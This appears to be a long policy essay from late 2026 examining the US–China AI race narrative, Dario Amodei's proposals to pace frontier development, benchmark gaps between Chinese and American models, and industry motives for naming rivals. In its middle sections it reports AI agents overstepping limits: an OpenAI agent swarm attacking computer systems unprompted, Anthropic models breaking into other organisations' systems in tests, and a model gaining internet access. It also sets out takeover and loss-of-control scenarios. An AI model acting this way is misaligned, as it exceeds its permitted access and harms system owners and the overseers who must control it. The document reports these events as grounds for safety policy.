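The majority's concern about new versions of Claude applies to every AI supplier. Judge Neomi Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box" at a hearing in May, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. In California, however, the government conceded that Claude is no riskier in this respect than other models. Anthropic differed from other suppliers in that it had stated its limits openly.

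On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, as The Next Web reported that month in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*. The ruling still stood in mid-November, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer.

### AI as the danger

In March 2023 an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a group concerned with extreme risks, called for a six-month pause in training the largest AI models. Elon Musk signed it. That May the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that placed the risk of human extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Altman, Hassabis and Amodei, who were competing with one another, all signed it. The statement named no country or company as the source of the danger.

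The next day, the researcher Katja Grace applied this to the idea of a race in a Time essay called *AI is not an arms race*. In an ordinary arms race, one side can hope to win by getting ahead. Grace compared AI to a crowd on thin ice with riches on the far shore. Everyone might get there by walking carefully, but if one person runs because a neighbour might, the ice may break under them all. This argument depends on powerful AI being hard to control. If it turns out to be easy to control, the first country to build it could win.

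Rendall and colleagues add loss of control to two older dangers of arms races, defeat and war. They argue that a country with a decisive advantage could rule the rest, but that a superintelligence that escaped its makers might rule instead. Matt Sheehan and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment went further when officials asked them who was winning the race between the United States and China. They replied, "Artificial intelligence is winning". This is a figure of speech, and people can lose control of a system that is not trying to defeat them.

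Amodei had long taken the danger seriously without wanting to slow down. In a January 2026 essay he warned that AI might seize power but also, according to Semafor's summary, wrote that democracies had to move fast to outpace autocracies. At the time he thought stopping or slowing AI was basically impossible, because autocracies would carry on.

Others in the industry were less resigned. On 28 July more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for "deliberately" pacing automated AI development, in which AI does much of the work of building better AI. In early September a former Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, drew wide attention with posts warning that AI development was speeding up dangerously.

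### "We must slow the pace"

On 12 September, Amodei (2026) changed his position in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, giving two reasons. First, AI had been advancing much faster since about that summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. Second, in July a swarm of OpenAI's AI agents had attacked computer systems, including those of the model-sharing site Hugging Face, without being told to. Amodei feared that within six to twelve months a similar swarm could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He admitted that the July attack had hurt nobody and cost little, so his forecast depends on how quickly such agents become more capable.

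He proposed three steps. Each frontier lab would give outside inspectors the kind of access its employees have, much as some banks have supervisors working on site. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress. Governments would help, because some of these agreements raise legal problems. Finally, democracies would try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, as far as anyone could verify that they were complying.

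Anthropic immediately committed to accepting the inspectors. Puel (2026), in *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l'IA (texte intégral)*, says this was the first time a lab had promised such measures on its own, but calls them modest. Inspectors can check whether a company keeps a promise to slow down, but that promise would come with the later steps.

Amodei still thought the 2023 call for a pause had made little sense. The models of that time could not deceive people or carry out cyberattacks to any serious degree, so researchers could have learned little from them about those dangers. But he now thought an extra year or two spent on making AI safe could greatly reduce the risk.

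He did not want to take that time if it meant losing the American lead. In a passage quoted in *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026), he warned that projects linked to China's Communist Party would run the safety risks that American companies were trying to avoid. Even if those projects avoided the risks, he expected them to be able to "militarily dominate democracies". American companies could therefore slow down only by as much as they were ahead. He also wanted tighter chip controls and action against distillation, in which a company trains its model on the outputs of a competitor's model. Under this plan, a slowdown of one or two years would require a lead of that length or an agreement with China.

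Bauschard argues that Amodei contradicts himself. When Amodei writes about safety, he fears that AI will escape human control, but when he writes about China, he assumes that AI will obey whichever government owns it. I think this criticism is partly unfair, since Amodei considers both possibilities and finds a Chinese lead dangerous either way. Bauschard is more convincing when he asks what the lead consists of, because a country can be ahead in language models and behind in robots or drone factories. He also warns that Beijing might respond to a large American lead by acting against Taiwan while it thought it still could.

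### The replies

Altman and Musk backed the essay within hours. Hassabis did too, according to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). Altman and Hassabis had signed the extinction statement in 2023, but endorsing a slowdown was a larger step, because their companies would have to take part.

The support also made critics suspicious. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed that commercial pressure made AI more dangerous, but objected to letting the industry police itself. Anthropic was ahead in the commercial race and preparing to sell shares to the public, so a slowdown might suit it. That motive explains Altman's support less well, since Karpf thought Anthropic was beating OpenAI.

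Trump replied with the posts declaring that whoever wins AI wins. Rendall and colleagues cite a New York Times report that he thought a smart president was enough to rein in AI. *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), an article in China's state-run Global Times, relays the other two replies from Reuters. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, said that the United States would lose its edge over China under a moratorium and that AI companies could regulate themselves. Bessent wanted AI labs held accountable for what they made, but thought it important to stay ahead of China.

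Johnson was rejecting something Amodei hadn't proposed, since the essay said pacing did not mean halting training. Bessent and Amodei agreed more than the headlines implied. Amodei had cited Bessent's view that a Chinese lead would be a grave danger, and they disagreed about whether to use some of the American lead for safety.

Critics of AI companies had been accused for years of helping China, and Amodei faced the same charge despite his tough line on the country. *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China* (Leavy, 2026) argued that a country could win either by reaching superintelligence first or by supplying the open-weight models that everyone else builds on. Leavy thought Amodei's plan threatened both, because inspectors can't recall a model that anyone has already downloaded. He has a point about open-weight models, where he thought China was already ahead. But the inability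 to recall those models is also a safety problem, and calling the plan a gift to China doesn't solve it.

In *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China*, Shultz (2026) accused Amodei of promoting an AI cold war. The experts in Qi's article said much the same of all the Americans involved. One of the experts, Ma Jihua, said that each company wanted the others to slow down and predicted that none really would. OpenAI did halt its most advanced training for eleven days from 20 September, but it did so because one of its own models had gained limited internet access, not as part of an agreement.

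### The November proposals

Amodei turned the idea into proposed legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November. Frontier labs would have to assess risks, submit to outside testing and accept inspectors, and the government could block dangerous training. A lab would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Four such waits would add eight to twelve months if the lab couldn't make up the time elsewhere. He still opposed a general pause.

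Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios's *AI leaders beg*. He meant that a company was shaping the rules for its own benefit. The objection has some merit, because inspections and paperwork burden small companies more than rich ones. But the rules would apply to frontier labs, and Anthropic would also lose time against its competitors during a compulsory wait. Whether the plan favours Anthropic depends largely on which companies a law would count as frontier labs.

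### A new rival or a second one?

Most of these speakers treated AI as a danger in addition to China, not in place of it. In September, Amodei explicitly refused to accept losing ground to China in return for safer AI. In his plan, the risk of losing control of AI is the reason to slow down, and China's progress limits how far American companies can do so. This is close to Aschenbrenner's idea of a lead as a safety margin.

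Sheehan and Cuéllar came closer to changing the rival, because they rejected the question of which country was winning. Trump and Johnson kept China as the rival and treated a slowdown mainly as a way to lose to it. Bessent also wanted to stay ahead of China, but he accepted that the labs should be accountable for what they build.

Having two rivals makes policy harder. Tighter chip controls might lengthen the American lead and leave more time for safety work, but they also give Beijing less reason to join the global coordination that Amodei's third step requires. He told CBS News that the "toughest dilemma" in his proposal was what to do if China and other adversaries chose not to slow down.

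## Is China running the same race?

Amodei's dilemma about what to do if China refuses to slow down depends on the assumption that China is pursuing the same goal as the American labs. The four parts of a race claim (competitors, a prize, a gap between the competitors and a consequence of losing) can be used to check this assumption against evidence from 2026.

### The case that the race is a fiction

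In a 2026 book chapter, "The Most Dangerous Fiction", Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh disputes the story that China is racing the United States to superintelligence and would use it to dominate the world permanently. Rendall and colleagues quote his conclusion that this story "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Ó hÉigeartaigh doesn't deny that Chinese companies build good AI or that the two countries compete.

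He observes that people in China mostly describe AI in other terms. He adds that many of the Americans who tell the story gain from it, through investments, looser rules or political influence. In a passage reproduced in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, he says that people increasingly use the story to justify progress regardless of the consequences. The danger his title refers to is that the story could come true if China concludes that it has to race.

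People who gain from a warning can still be right, so the question depends on what people in China are saying and doing. The argument that China is not running the same race is weakest on Chinese companies. A Transformer article based on a paper that Ó hÉigeartaigh co-wrote acknowledges that the heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have voiced ambitions to build AGI. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, went further in September 2025, telling the company's annual conference that AGI was only a starting point and the goal was superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues cite an NBC News report from the following month, headlined "China is starting to talk about AI superintelligence".

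Transformer plays these ambitions down because the companies have so much less money. Zhipu had raised about $2 billion, while Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI. But a company with a small budget may still be trying to win, even if it is unlikely to. Transformer's better argument is that Chinese scientists mean different things by AGI. Zhu Songchun, who leads the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, doubts that ever larger language models will get there. He and Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, think that true AGI needs a body that can act in the physical world. Anyone who believes this has reason to spend money on robots where an American lab would spend it on data centres.

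China also has many competing AI companies, so an American lab that overtakes one of them has not beaten China. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, counts three leading companies in America and a changing group of dozens in China. Attention there moved quickly in 2026, from DeepSeek's V4 in April to a model from Zhipu, now called Z.ai, in June and Moonshot's Kimi K3 in July. These companies compete with each other at least as directly as with OpenAI.

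Rendall and colleagues find that the Chinese government is not obviously talking or acting, at least in public, as if it wanted to reach superintelligence first. They also see neither the secrecy nor the technology controls that marked the nuclear arms race. Transformer adds that Beijing has made no concerted move to centralise computing power, which a state project to build AGI in the American style would need. A secret project is possible, but it would have to take chips from companies that already complain of having too few.

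### What Beijing has written about AGI

The State Council's 2017 plan to lead the world in AI by 2030 measured progress largely by the size of the industry. Its AI+ Initiative of August 2025 is the most comprehensive statement of China's national AI strategy. According to Transformer, the initiative does not mention AGI or superintelligence. It is modelled on Internet+, a 2015 programme to get businesses online, and aims for more than 70 percent adoption of AI devices and agents by 2027 and more than 90 percent by 2030. China's top economic planning body, writing in the People's Daily, compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet.

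China's 15th Five-Year Plan, which the legislature passed on 12 March 2026, mentions AGI. The draft included a promise to "explore development paths of artificial general intelligence", according to Xinhua's *China to advance smart economy, promote digital, intelligent development* (2026). The phrase comes after a list of other technologies to encourage, such as AI agents and robots. Trivium China's *15th Five-Year Plan puts AI at center of digital economy agenda* (2026) calls the plan the first consequential national policy document to mention AGI. In April 2023, the Communist Party's Politburo had asked officials to pay attention to AGI, but only in the summary of a meeting.

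So the official position has moved only slightly. The promise to explore development paths sets no date or budget and doesn't specify a method. The Chinese term for AGI also translates more directly as "general-purpose artificial intelligence", which suggests a tool with many uses more than a machine that outdoes people at everything. According to the German Marshall Fund's *China's Next Technology Push*, the plan mainly emphasizes spreading practical AI through the economy.

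MIT FutureTech's *China intensifies push to become world leader in tech and AI* (2026) reports that the Chinese government pledged "extraordinary measures" to become a global leader in AI and quantum technology. Meicen Sun, a researcher quoted there, recalls that five years earlier Chinese policymakers were mostly worried about falling too far behind.

The armed forces have aims of their own, and the plan gives priority to what Chinese officers call "intelligentised" warfare, with an emphasis on AI, unmanned and autonomous systems and networked information, according to the defence publisher Janes. American planners have good reason to take this seriously, and it fits the security dilemma well. But an army can want better drones and faster targeting without expecting superintelligence, so this is evidence of military competition but little evidence of a race to AGI.

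Official documents are also imperfect evidence of what a government intends. The US government didn't mention that some of its officials were thinking about AGI when it restricted chip exports in 2022, and Chinese officials may be just as discreet. But China's documents are consistent with how its government has acted, and the carefully limited wording of 2026 would be an odd choice for a country trying to rally its scientists to a race.

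### How officials and state media describe the contest

When Chinese officials address foreigners, they usually reject the idea that one country will win. Two days after Amodei's September essay, the Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only hamper the global governance of AI. *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance* (Chen, 2026) quotes Xin Qiang of Fudan University, who warned that a winner-takes-all approach would make it harder to agree on common rules. Xin also said that governance should not become a way to lock in existing advantages or hold back other countries.

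The state-run newspaper Global Times made that charge directly against the American executives in *How US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown* (2026). In it, the analyst Zhang Xiaorong says they wanted to go "from racers to rule-setters", and the academic Liang Huaixin calls Amodei's demands an attempt to "consolidate technological hegemony". The reporters point out that Amodei published his essay the day after news of Anthropic's plan to raise $100 billion from a share sale. They also quote David Sacks's charge of regulatory capture, though Sacks, unlike Global Times, wants American technology to win.

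The charge of containment is partly correct, since Amodei openly planned to keep China behind. But that doesn't make the safety concerns false. Chen's own article mentions four incidents in which Anthropic's models broke into other organisations' systems during tests, as well as OpenAI's admission that GPT-6 Astra had reached the company's "critical" threshold for cyber danger. Washington had also been restricting China's access to chips for four years before any of these executives called for a slowdown.

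Chinese state media reject the idea of a race but still report how China compares with the United States. The Global Times article says that Chinese models made up 41 percent of downloads on Hugging Face, more than the American share, and a China Daily headline in October said China was "narrowing AI gap with US". Both papers publish in English for foreign readers, so they are better evidence of how Beijing wants to appear abroad than of what its leaders believe. A country that is behind also has an obvious interest in arguing that nobody should lock in a lead.

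### How large is the gap?

Several organisations have measured the gap between Chinese and American models in 2026. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) tested DeepSeek's V4 Pro in April. Epoch AI, a research group, keeps a running list, *Open-weight models*, of models that anyone can download, the best of which are mostly Chinese. *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), compares hacking skills. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) reports figures from Stanford's AI Index and Bloomberg Intelligence. EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) reports how quickly the model reached the level of one American model and how it scores on the Intelligence Index of the testing firm Artificial Analysis.

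| Date in 2026 | What was compared with the best US or closed models | Gap | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Best Chinese model (Stanford's AI Index) | 2.7 percent | China Daily |
| May | DeepSeek V4 Pro, in five fields | About 8 months | CAISI |
| May | Open-weight models, general ability | 4 months | Epoch AI |
| July | Open-weight models, hacking | 4–7 months | AISI |
| October | Open-weight models, hacking | 6–7 months | Epoch AI |
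| October | Best Chinese models (Bloomberg Intelligence) | About 3 percent | China Daily |
| October | Chinese models, as estimated by Zhang Yaqin of Tsinghua University | 2–3 months | China Daily |
| December | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Reached the level of one closed US model within 93 days | EconoTimes |
| December | Kimi K3.1 Pro (Artificial Analysis, Intelligence Index) | 11–12 points | EconoTimes |

The gap looks smallest in percentage scores, because no model can be far ahead on a test that every good model nearly solves. In CAISI's results, V4 Pro scored 96 percent on a mathematics competition and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 99. On rewriting software in another programming language, V4 Pro scored 44 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 78. An average that leans towards easy tests will therefore make the two models look nearly equal.

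CAISI deals with this by estimating an ability for each model and a difficulty for each task, much as examiners do with pupils and exam questions. A model of ability θ solves a task of difficulty δ with probability 1/(1 + e^−(θ−δ)). On CAISI's reported scale, 200 extra points triple the odds of success. V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5 had roughly twelve times the odds of solving any given task. On a task that V4 Pro would solve half the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93 percent of the time. V4 Pro scored close to GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months earlier.

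On the tests that DeepSeek chose for its own report, by contrast, V4 Pro was about as good as American models only two months old. Developers can pick tests that suit their models, and published questions can end up in the training data. CAISI chose its tests in advance, and two of them were not public. It also reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores to check that it was running the model properly. *How far behind are open models?*, an earlier analysis covering 17 tests, found the same pattern, with open models 8 to 10 months behind on private tests and 4 to 6 months behind on public ones.

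A model can also lead in one field and trail badly in another. Kimi K3, released in July, ranked above Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at building the visible parts of websites. Axios wrote in *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026) that the model had "all but erased" the American lead. A week later, British and American government testers reported that it scored 32.2 percent on tests of hacking skills, while the top American models averaged 76.2 percent (Shen, 2026, *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*).

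Converting the gap into months also involves a choice of method. Companies release models every few weeks or months, so a Chinese model's score usually falls between those of two American ones. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 explains that comparing it with the higher-scoring model makes the gap too small, while using the lower-scoring one makes it too large. scaling01 recommends fitting smooth curves to both countries' results instead, as CAISI does.

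On the tests that are hardest to prepare for, the American lead in 2026 was mostly between four and eight months. This is close to the long-run average. Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14. The British estimates of the lead in hacking fell from 6–10 months during most of 2025 to 4–7 in July 2026 and have broadly held since. All these figures compare released models, so any American lab with a better unreleased model is further ahead than they show.

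### Chips, money and borrowed progress

The American advantage over China is larger in AI inputs, such as money and computing power, than in outputs. Global Times itself lists some of Anthropic's purchases of computing power: $35 billion from Lambda, $45 billion from Nscale and more than $100 billion from Amazon over ten years. Alibaba, one of China's biggest spenders, promised in February 2025 to invest at least 380 billion yuan (about $53 billion) in AI and cloud computing over three years. American private investment in AI was $285.9 billion in 2025, according to Caixin Global (2026), citing Stanford.

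China's total computing power is hard to establish, partly because so much of it was smuggled in or rented abroad. Yu Xiaohui, a former head of a government research academy, told China Daily that the country had built a great deal of capacity but could not use all of it smoothly. Different Chinese chips often need different software, so developers lose time adapting their models. The shortage of computing power has also encouraged developers to use it sparingly. CAISI found that V4 Pro cost less to run than the most comparable American model on five of seven tests.

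Parekh's *China's Growing US Tech Eclipse, Huawei at the Lead* (2026) says Chinese developers stayed close behind with the help of smuggled and rented Nvidia chips and the outputs of American models. Training on those outputs is called distillation, and Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026) warns that it could undercut the chip controls. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company reports and government documents and found that distillation methods were becoming more sophisticated.

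In November 2026 all three became harder to get. Washington restricted the rental of chips abroad, and OpenAI and Anthropic tightened their defences against distillation. Moonshot usually releases a major model every six months but expects to take twelve or more if it loses all its overseas computing, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026) reports that Z.ai's next flagship, GLM-5.5, was already late. Parekh expects the American lead, now three to six months, to grow to nine.

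These forecasts came within two weeks of the new rule, before anyone could know how well it would work. If they are right, the small gap of mid-2026 partly reflected what China could obtain from the United States, and is a poor guide to what Chinese companies can do alone. Distillation in particular can bring a company close to the model it copies, but does little to help the company surpass that model.

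### What is a lead of months worth?

Aschenbrenner argued that a lead of months could turn into lasting dominance. But so far a lead has only delayed rivals' access to a capability, because followers have kept catching up with whatever the leaders released. In December 2024, DeepSeek's V3 drew almost level with OpenAI's GPT-4o, then seven months old, with a combined score of 94.1 against 95.5, according to the research firm SemiAnalysis. Interconnects' *What comes next with open models* estimates that open models have always been 6 to 18 months behind the best closed ones, on far smaller budgets. The pattern holds even in hacking, where the American lead is comparatively large. The British testers found that Kimi K3.1 Pro, released in October, performed about as well on three simulated networks as a model that Anthropic had released in June.

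The United States also had a much longer lead in a more destructive technology, the atomic bomb, but its monopoly ended after four years. AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security* (2025) points out that the monopoly gave the country enormous influence, but the arms race that followed brought it closer to destruction than ever before.

Another objection is that the country that invents a technology may not gain the most from it. If AI is like electricity, most of the gains will go to countries that use it widely. In a 2024 book, the political scientist Jeffrey Ding argued from history that the United States overtook Britain less through invention than through training many more engineers who could put machines to work across the economy. The AI+ Initiative is a bet that wide use will matter more for AI too. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia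 AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, told Transformer that this approach suits a country with strong industry, plenty of data from particular trades and many mid-level engineers, but fewer advanced chips.

By that standard China may be doing better than the tests suggest. In early October DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash was the most-used model on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models, and handled about 85 trillion tokens, or pieces of text, in thirty days. But OpenRouter's customers are mostly developers who shop around, so they are not typical of all users. Beijing's strategy also depends on spreading AI, which China has yet to prove it does well, and Ding has argued that the country is worse at spreading technologies than at inventing them.

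Both objections assume that AI will go on improving at a pace that followers can match. If instead American models reached superintelligence while Chinese ones were still approaching it, a lead of one or two years could outweigh any Chinese advantage in drones and humanoid robots, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*. The post reasons that people who expected this would not be so relaxed about being that far behind. Chinese leaders' relaxed attitude is therefore a further sign that they don't see AI this way, though it doesn't show that they are right.

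If AI now speeds up AI research, as Amodei says it does, a seven-month lead also represents more progress than it did in 2024. Chinese companies can use AI to speed up their own research too, but with fewer chips they can run fewer copies of it and fewer experiments. A dominant lead would therefore require AI to improve itself very quickly and the follower to be cut off from chips, model outputs and stolen secrets. Researchers disagree about how likely such rapid self-improvement is. Cutting off the follower became a little more likely in November 2026, although Rendall and colleagues note that some analysts expect espionage to wipe out any advantage.

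*The Manhattan Trap* (2025), by Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman, distinguishes keeping a general technological advantage over China from racing it to superintelligence. The competition for general advantage is real. Chinese and American companies compete for the same users, both armies want better AI, both governments want their country to lead, and the United States is some months ahead. Someone can want to keep that lead for commercial or military reasons without believing in a race to superintelligence. The case for such a race assumes that the Chinese government is trying to reach superintelligence first, for which there is little evidence, and that the loser could never recover, which remains a forecast. The aims of Chinese companies are less clear, because some do say they want AGI or superintelligence, and they would be in a stronger position to pursue it if their government started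 to believe what Americans say about the race.

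## Why does the named rival change?

Americans talk about a race to superintelligence far more than the Chinese government does, so events in China can't be the whole reason Americans named China as the rival. Those events also can't explain why some of the same people had earlier named Google, or later named AI itself.

There are four main explanations. The threat itself may have changed. Speakers may have wanted public money, military contracts or lighter rules. They may have sincerely believed that AGI was near and that whoever built it first would dominate everyone else. Or their audience may have changed, as companies that once had to win over recruits and investors began to need the US government's support. The table shows what we would expect to see if each explanation were true.

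| Explanation | When the rival should change | Who should name the new rival |
|---|---|---|
| The threat changed | Soon after an event that outsiders can check, such as a strong new model | People who study the rival, including those with nothing to sell |
| Money, contracts or lighter rules | When a budget, a contract or a bill is under discussion | Those who stand to gain |
| Belief that AGI is near and decisive | After a jump in what AI can do | People who expect AGI soon, in private as well as in public |
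| A new audience | When the speaker starts to address someone else | The same person, who names different rivals to different listeners |

More than one of these explanations can be true, since a chief executive can believe in a threat, profit from it and mention it mainly to senators. Private remarks help distinguish them, because people have less to gain from posturing in private. Cases in which someone argues for a policy that costs them money also help.

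### "When the Chips Are Down"

The most detailed case that self-interest explains the change is *When the Chips Are Down*, a paper of 28 April 2026 by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Yi-Ling Lu, Coleman Snell and Shakeel Hashim. It traces how the technology industry used the idea of a race with China to promote export controls, military partnerships and lighter regulation. Rendall and colleagues cite the paper when they write that a race narrative has taken hold in the United States. Lu's article in Transformer takes much of its content from the paper, and Hashim edits Transformer, so the article is not independent confirmation.

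Lu makes a historical argument, putting advertisements, testimony, company submissions and press reports in date order and comparing what people said about China with what they wanted from the government. Those with influence under Biden included Eric Schmidt, his think tank the Special Competitive Studies Project, and researchers at CSET and RAND. Open Philanthropy, a foundation backed by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, funded CSET, RAND and a fellowship that placed AI specialists in congressional offices and federal agencies.

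Under Trump, influence passed to people close to the investor Peter Thiel, Scale AI and Marc Andreessen's investment firm, Andreessen Horowitz. Among Trump's AI appointees, Sriram Krishnan had been a partner at Andreessen Horowitz and Michael Kratsios a managing director at Scale AI. David Sacks had invested in Palantir, Meta, Amazon and xAI. Schmidt's circle wanted to keep chips from China, while Sacks and his allies wanted few rules and wide sales, but everyone involved said China must not win. The change in who had influence would help to explain why policy reversed in 2025, when nothing suggested that Chinese AI had become less of a threat.

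It is harder to show that these connections caused the reversal. Trump may have picked Sacks because the two already agreed. Most of Lu's examples are also of companies that mentioned China and wanted something. Lu doesn't count how often companies lobbied without mentioning China, or how often people with nothing to sell brought it up, so the strength of the link is unclear. Lu accepts that some who tell the story are "true believers with legitimate concerns". Lu also discloses that Transformer's main funder is Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving.

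*Analysing the US-China "AI Cold War" Narrative*, a review of the academic and policy literature by He and Heeks, gives companies a smaller role. It found that the framing came largely from state actors and policy commentators, who saw AI as a matter of national security because it has both civilian and military uses. If this is right, the companies used a fear that officials already had. Trump's first National Security Strategy supports this view, since it named China as a challenger in 2017 without any special concern for AI.

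### What OpenAI reportedly said in 2017

In April 2026 the New Yorker published *Sam Altman May Control Our Future—Can He Be Trusted?*, an article by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz. They later discussed it on a Lawfare podcast, *Sam Altman with Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz* (Klonick, Farrow and Marantz, 2026). The podcast's three main concerns are national security, possible fraud and OpenAI's safety record. Two of its stories are about rivals.

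Landymore reports in *OpenAI Staffers Horrified When Senior Leadership Hatched "Insane" Plan* that Altman repeatedly told US intelligence officials, from 2017 on, that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project". When officials asked for his source, he answered, "I've heard things." Kanchwala (2026), in *Sam Altman Accused Of Attempting To Secure Billions From US Government*, adds that intelligence agencies found no evidence of such a programme. Landymore writes that an official concluded Altman had "made it all up", but the official is quoted as saying only that the claim "was just being used as a sales pitch". Altman could have believed a rumour and still used it to raise money. Beijing had published its AI plan in July 2017, and he may have heard an exaggerated account of it, though he gave the officials nothing they could check.

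The other story concerns what OpenAI staff called the "countries plan". Page Hedley, a policy adviser, had presented ways to avoid a global arms race in AI. Greg Brockman reportedly proposed the opposite, that OpenAI could make money by setting rival governments against each other, for instance by getting China and Russia to bid for its technology. Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, described the plan as "a prisoner's dilemma, where all of the nations need to give us funding". He meant that each government would pay because it feared the others would, although all of them might be better off if none did.

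OpenAI calls this account "ridiculous". PC Gamer's *OpenAI reportedly kicked around an 'insane' plan* quotes the company as saying that at most "ideas were batted around at a high level" about how to encourage cooperation between nations. The New Yorker says it reviewed documents from the time. It reports that the plan was popular with executives, who dropped it only after employees talked of quitting. Clark now works for Anthropic, an OpenAI competitor, so the documents should carry more weight than his memory.

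If both stories are accurate, Altman presented China to intelligence officials as a threat, while his colleagues considered it a possible customer when they discussed fundraising. In the founders' emails that year, the company to beat was still Google. We would expect these differences if the choice of rival depended on the audience. They don't prove that Altman's warning was insincere, because Brockman, not Altman, reportedly proposed the countries plan.

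### Six Senate hearings

By 2023 the audience included Congress. Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, studied 15 hours of testimony from six hearings on AI oversight that a Senate Judiciary subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024. Leach sorted passages into themes and looked for ideas that industry witnesses put forward and senators took up. Leach found three: that AI will bring enormous benefits, that it is inevitable, and what Leach calls "AI nationalism", the belief that American companies are building technology that promotes the country's values and interests.

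AI nationalism is broader than a wish to beat China. Rijul Gupta, who runs DeepMedia, warned senators against copying China's state-driven regulation and preferred what he called the American market-driven approach. He was citing China as an example of bad rules rather than arguing that it might win. William Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist, came closer to race framing when he asked senators to weigh security concerns against "preserving the U.S. lead". Senator Chris Coons was troubled that Beijing wanted AI to "reinforce the core values of the Chinese Communist Party".

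Leach argues that senators picked up such ideas from industry, but the order of the quotations doesn't establish this. Coons spoke at the first hearing, before Dally testified at the third and Gupta at the fifth. The executives Leach quotes from the first hearing, Altman and IBM's Christina Montgomery, asked for rules that would not hinder innovation or small companies, and did not mention China in the quoted passages. Coons may well have been worried about China before the hearing.

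Leach also gives examples rather than frequencies, so readers cannot tell whether industry witnesses raised China more often than the professors did. Even the number of witnesses is uncertain, because Leach gives it as 21 in one place but says in another that ten of sixteen came from industry.

Two years after the first of these hearings, both parties were describing AI as a race. At a Senate hearing in May 2025, the Republican Ted Cruz said that "America has to beat China in the AI race" and the Democrat Maria Cantwell said that "we want to win against China". Altman asked the senators for "sensible regulation that does not slow us down". Speakers could name China as the rival without opposing safety rules. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), which collects these remarks, also quotes Biden's farewell address that January, in which he insisted that America, not China, must lead but warned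 of new threats "unless safeguards are in place".

### Following the money

Technology companies cited competition with China to oppose rules that had little to do with AI. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, collected examples from 2018 to 2022. In 2019 Sheryl Sandberg, then Facebook's second-in-command, answered calls to break up American firms by saying that Chinese companies "are not going to be broken up". In 2021 an industry lobby whose members included Amazon, Apple, Google and Facebook argued that several competition bills threatened national security. Twelve former defence and intelligence officials then made a similar argument in a letter, and Politico found that all twelve had ties to organisations funded by or linked to big technology companies. In 2022 the US Chamber of Commerce cited the race with China in opposing a federal privacy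 bill.

China was an awkward example to use against competition and privacy rules, because its government was taking antitrust action against Alibaba and Tencent and had passed its own data-protection laws. The argument also didn't always work. In a July 2021 order, Biden declared that the answer to foreign monopolies was more competition, not tolerance of domestic monopolies.

Military contracts are a more direct benefit. The Pentagon's budget request for AI rose from roughly $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, according to Transformer, which uses a narrower count than Bloomberg Government's $5 billion for 2020. Scale AI and Palantir, which sells data-analysis software to armies and intelligence agencies, both pushed for bigger AI budgets to counter China. Alexandr Wang of Scale AI told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times more on AI than the United States.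 Palantir's chief executive, Alex Karp, described the choice as "either: we own AI or our adversaries China and Russia own AI". Scale AI won a $249 million Pentagon deal in 2022, and Palantir won contracts worth up to $10 billion, though there is no commitment to spend that much. The timing is consistent with the companies acting out of self-interest, but the Pentagon may have wanted the software anyway.

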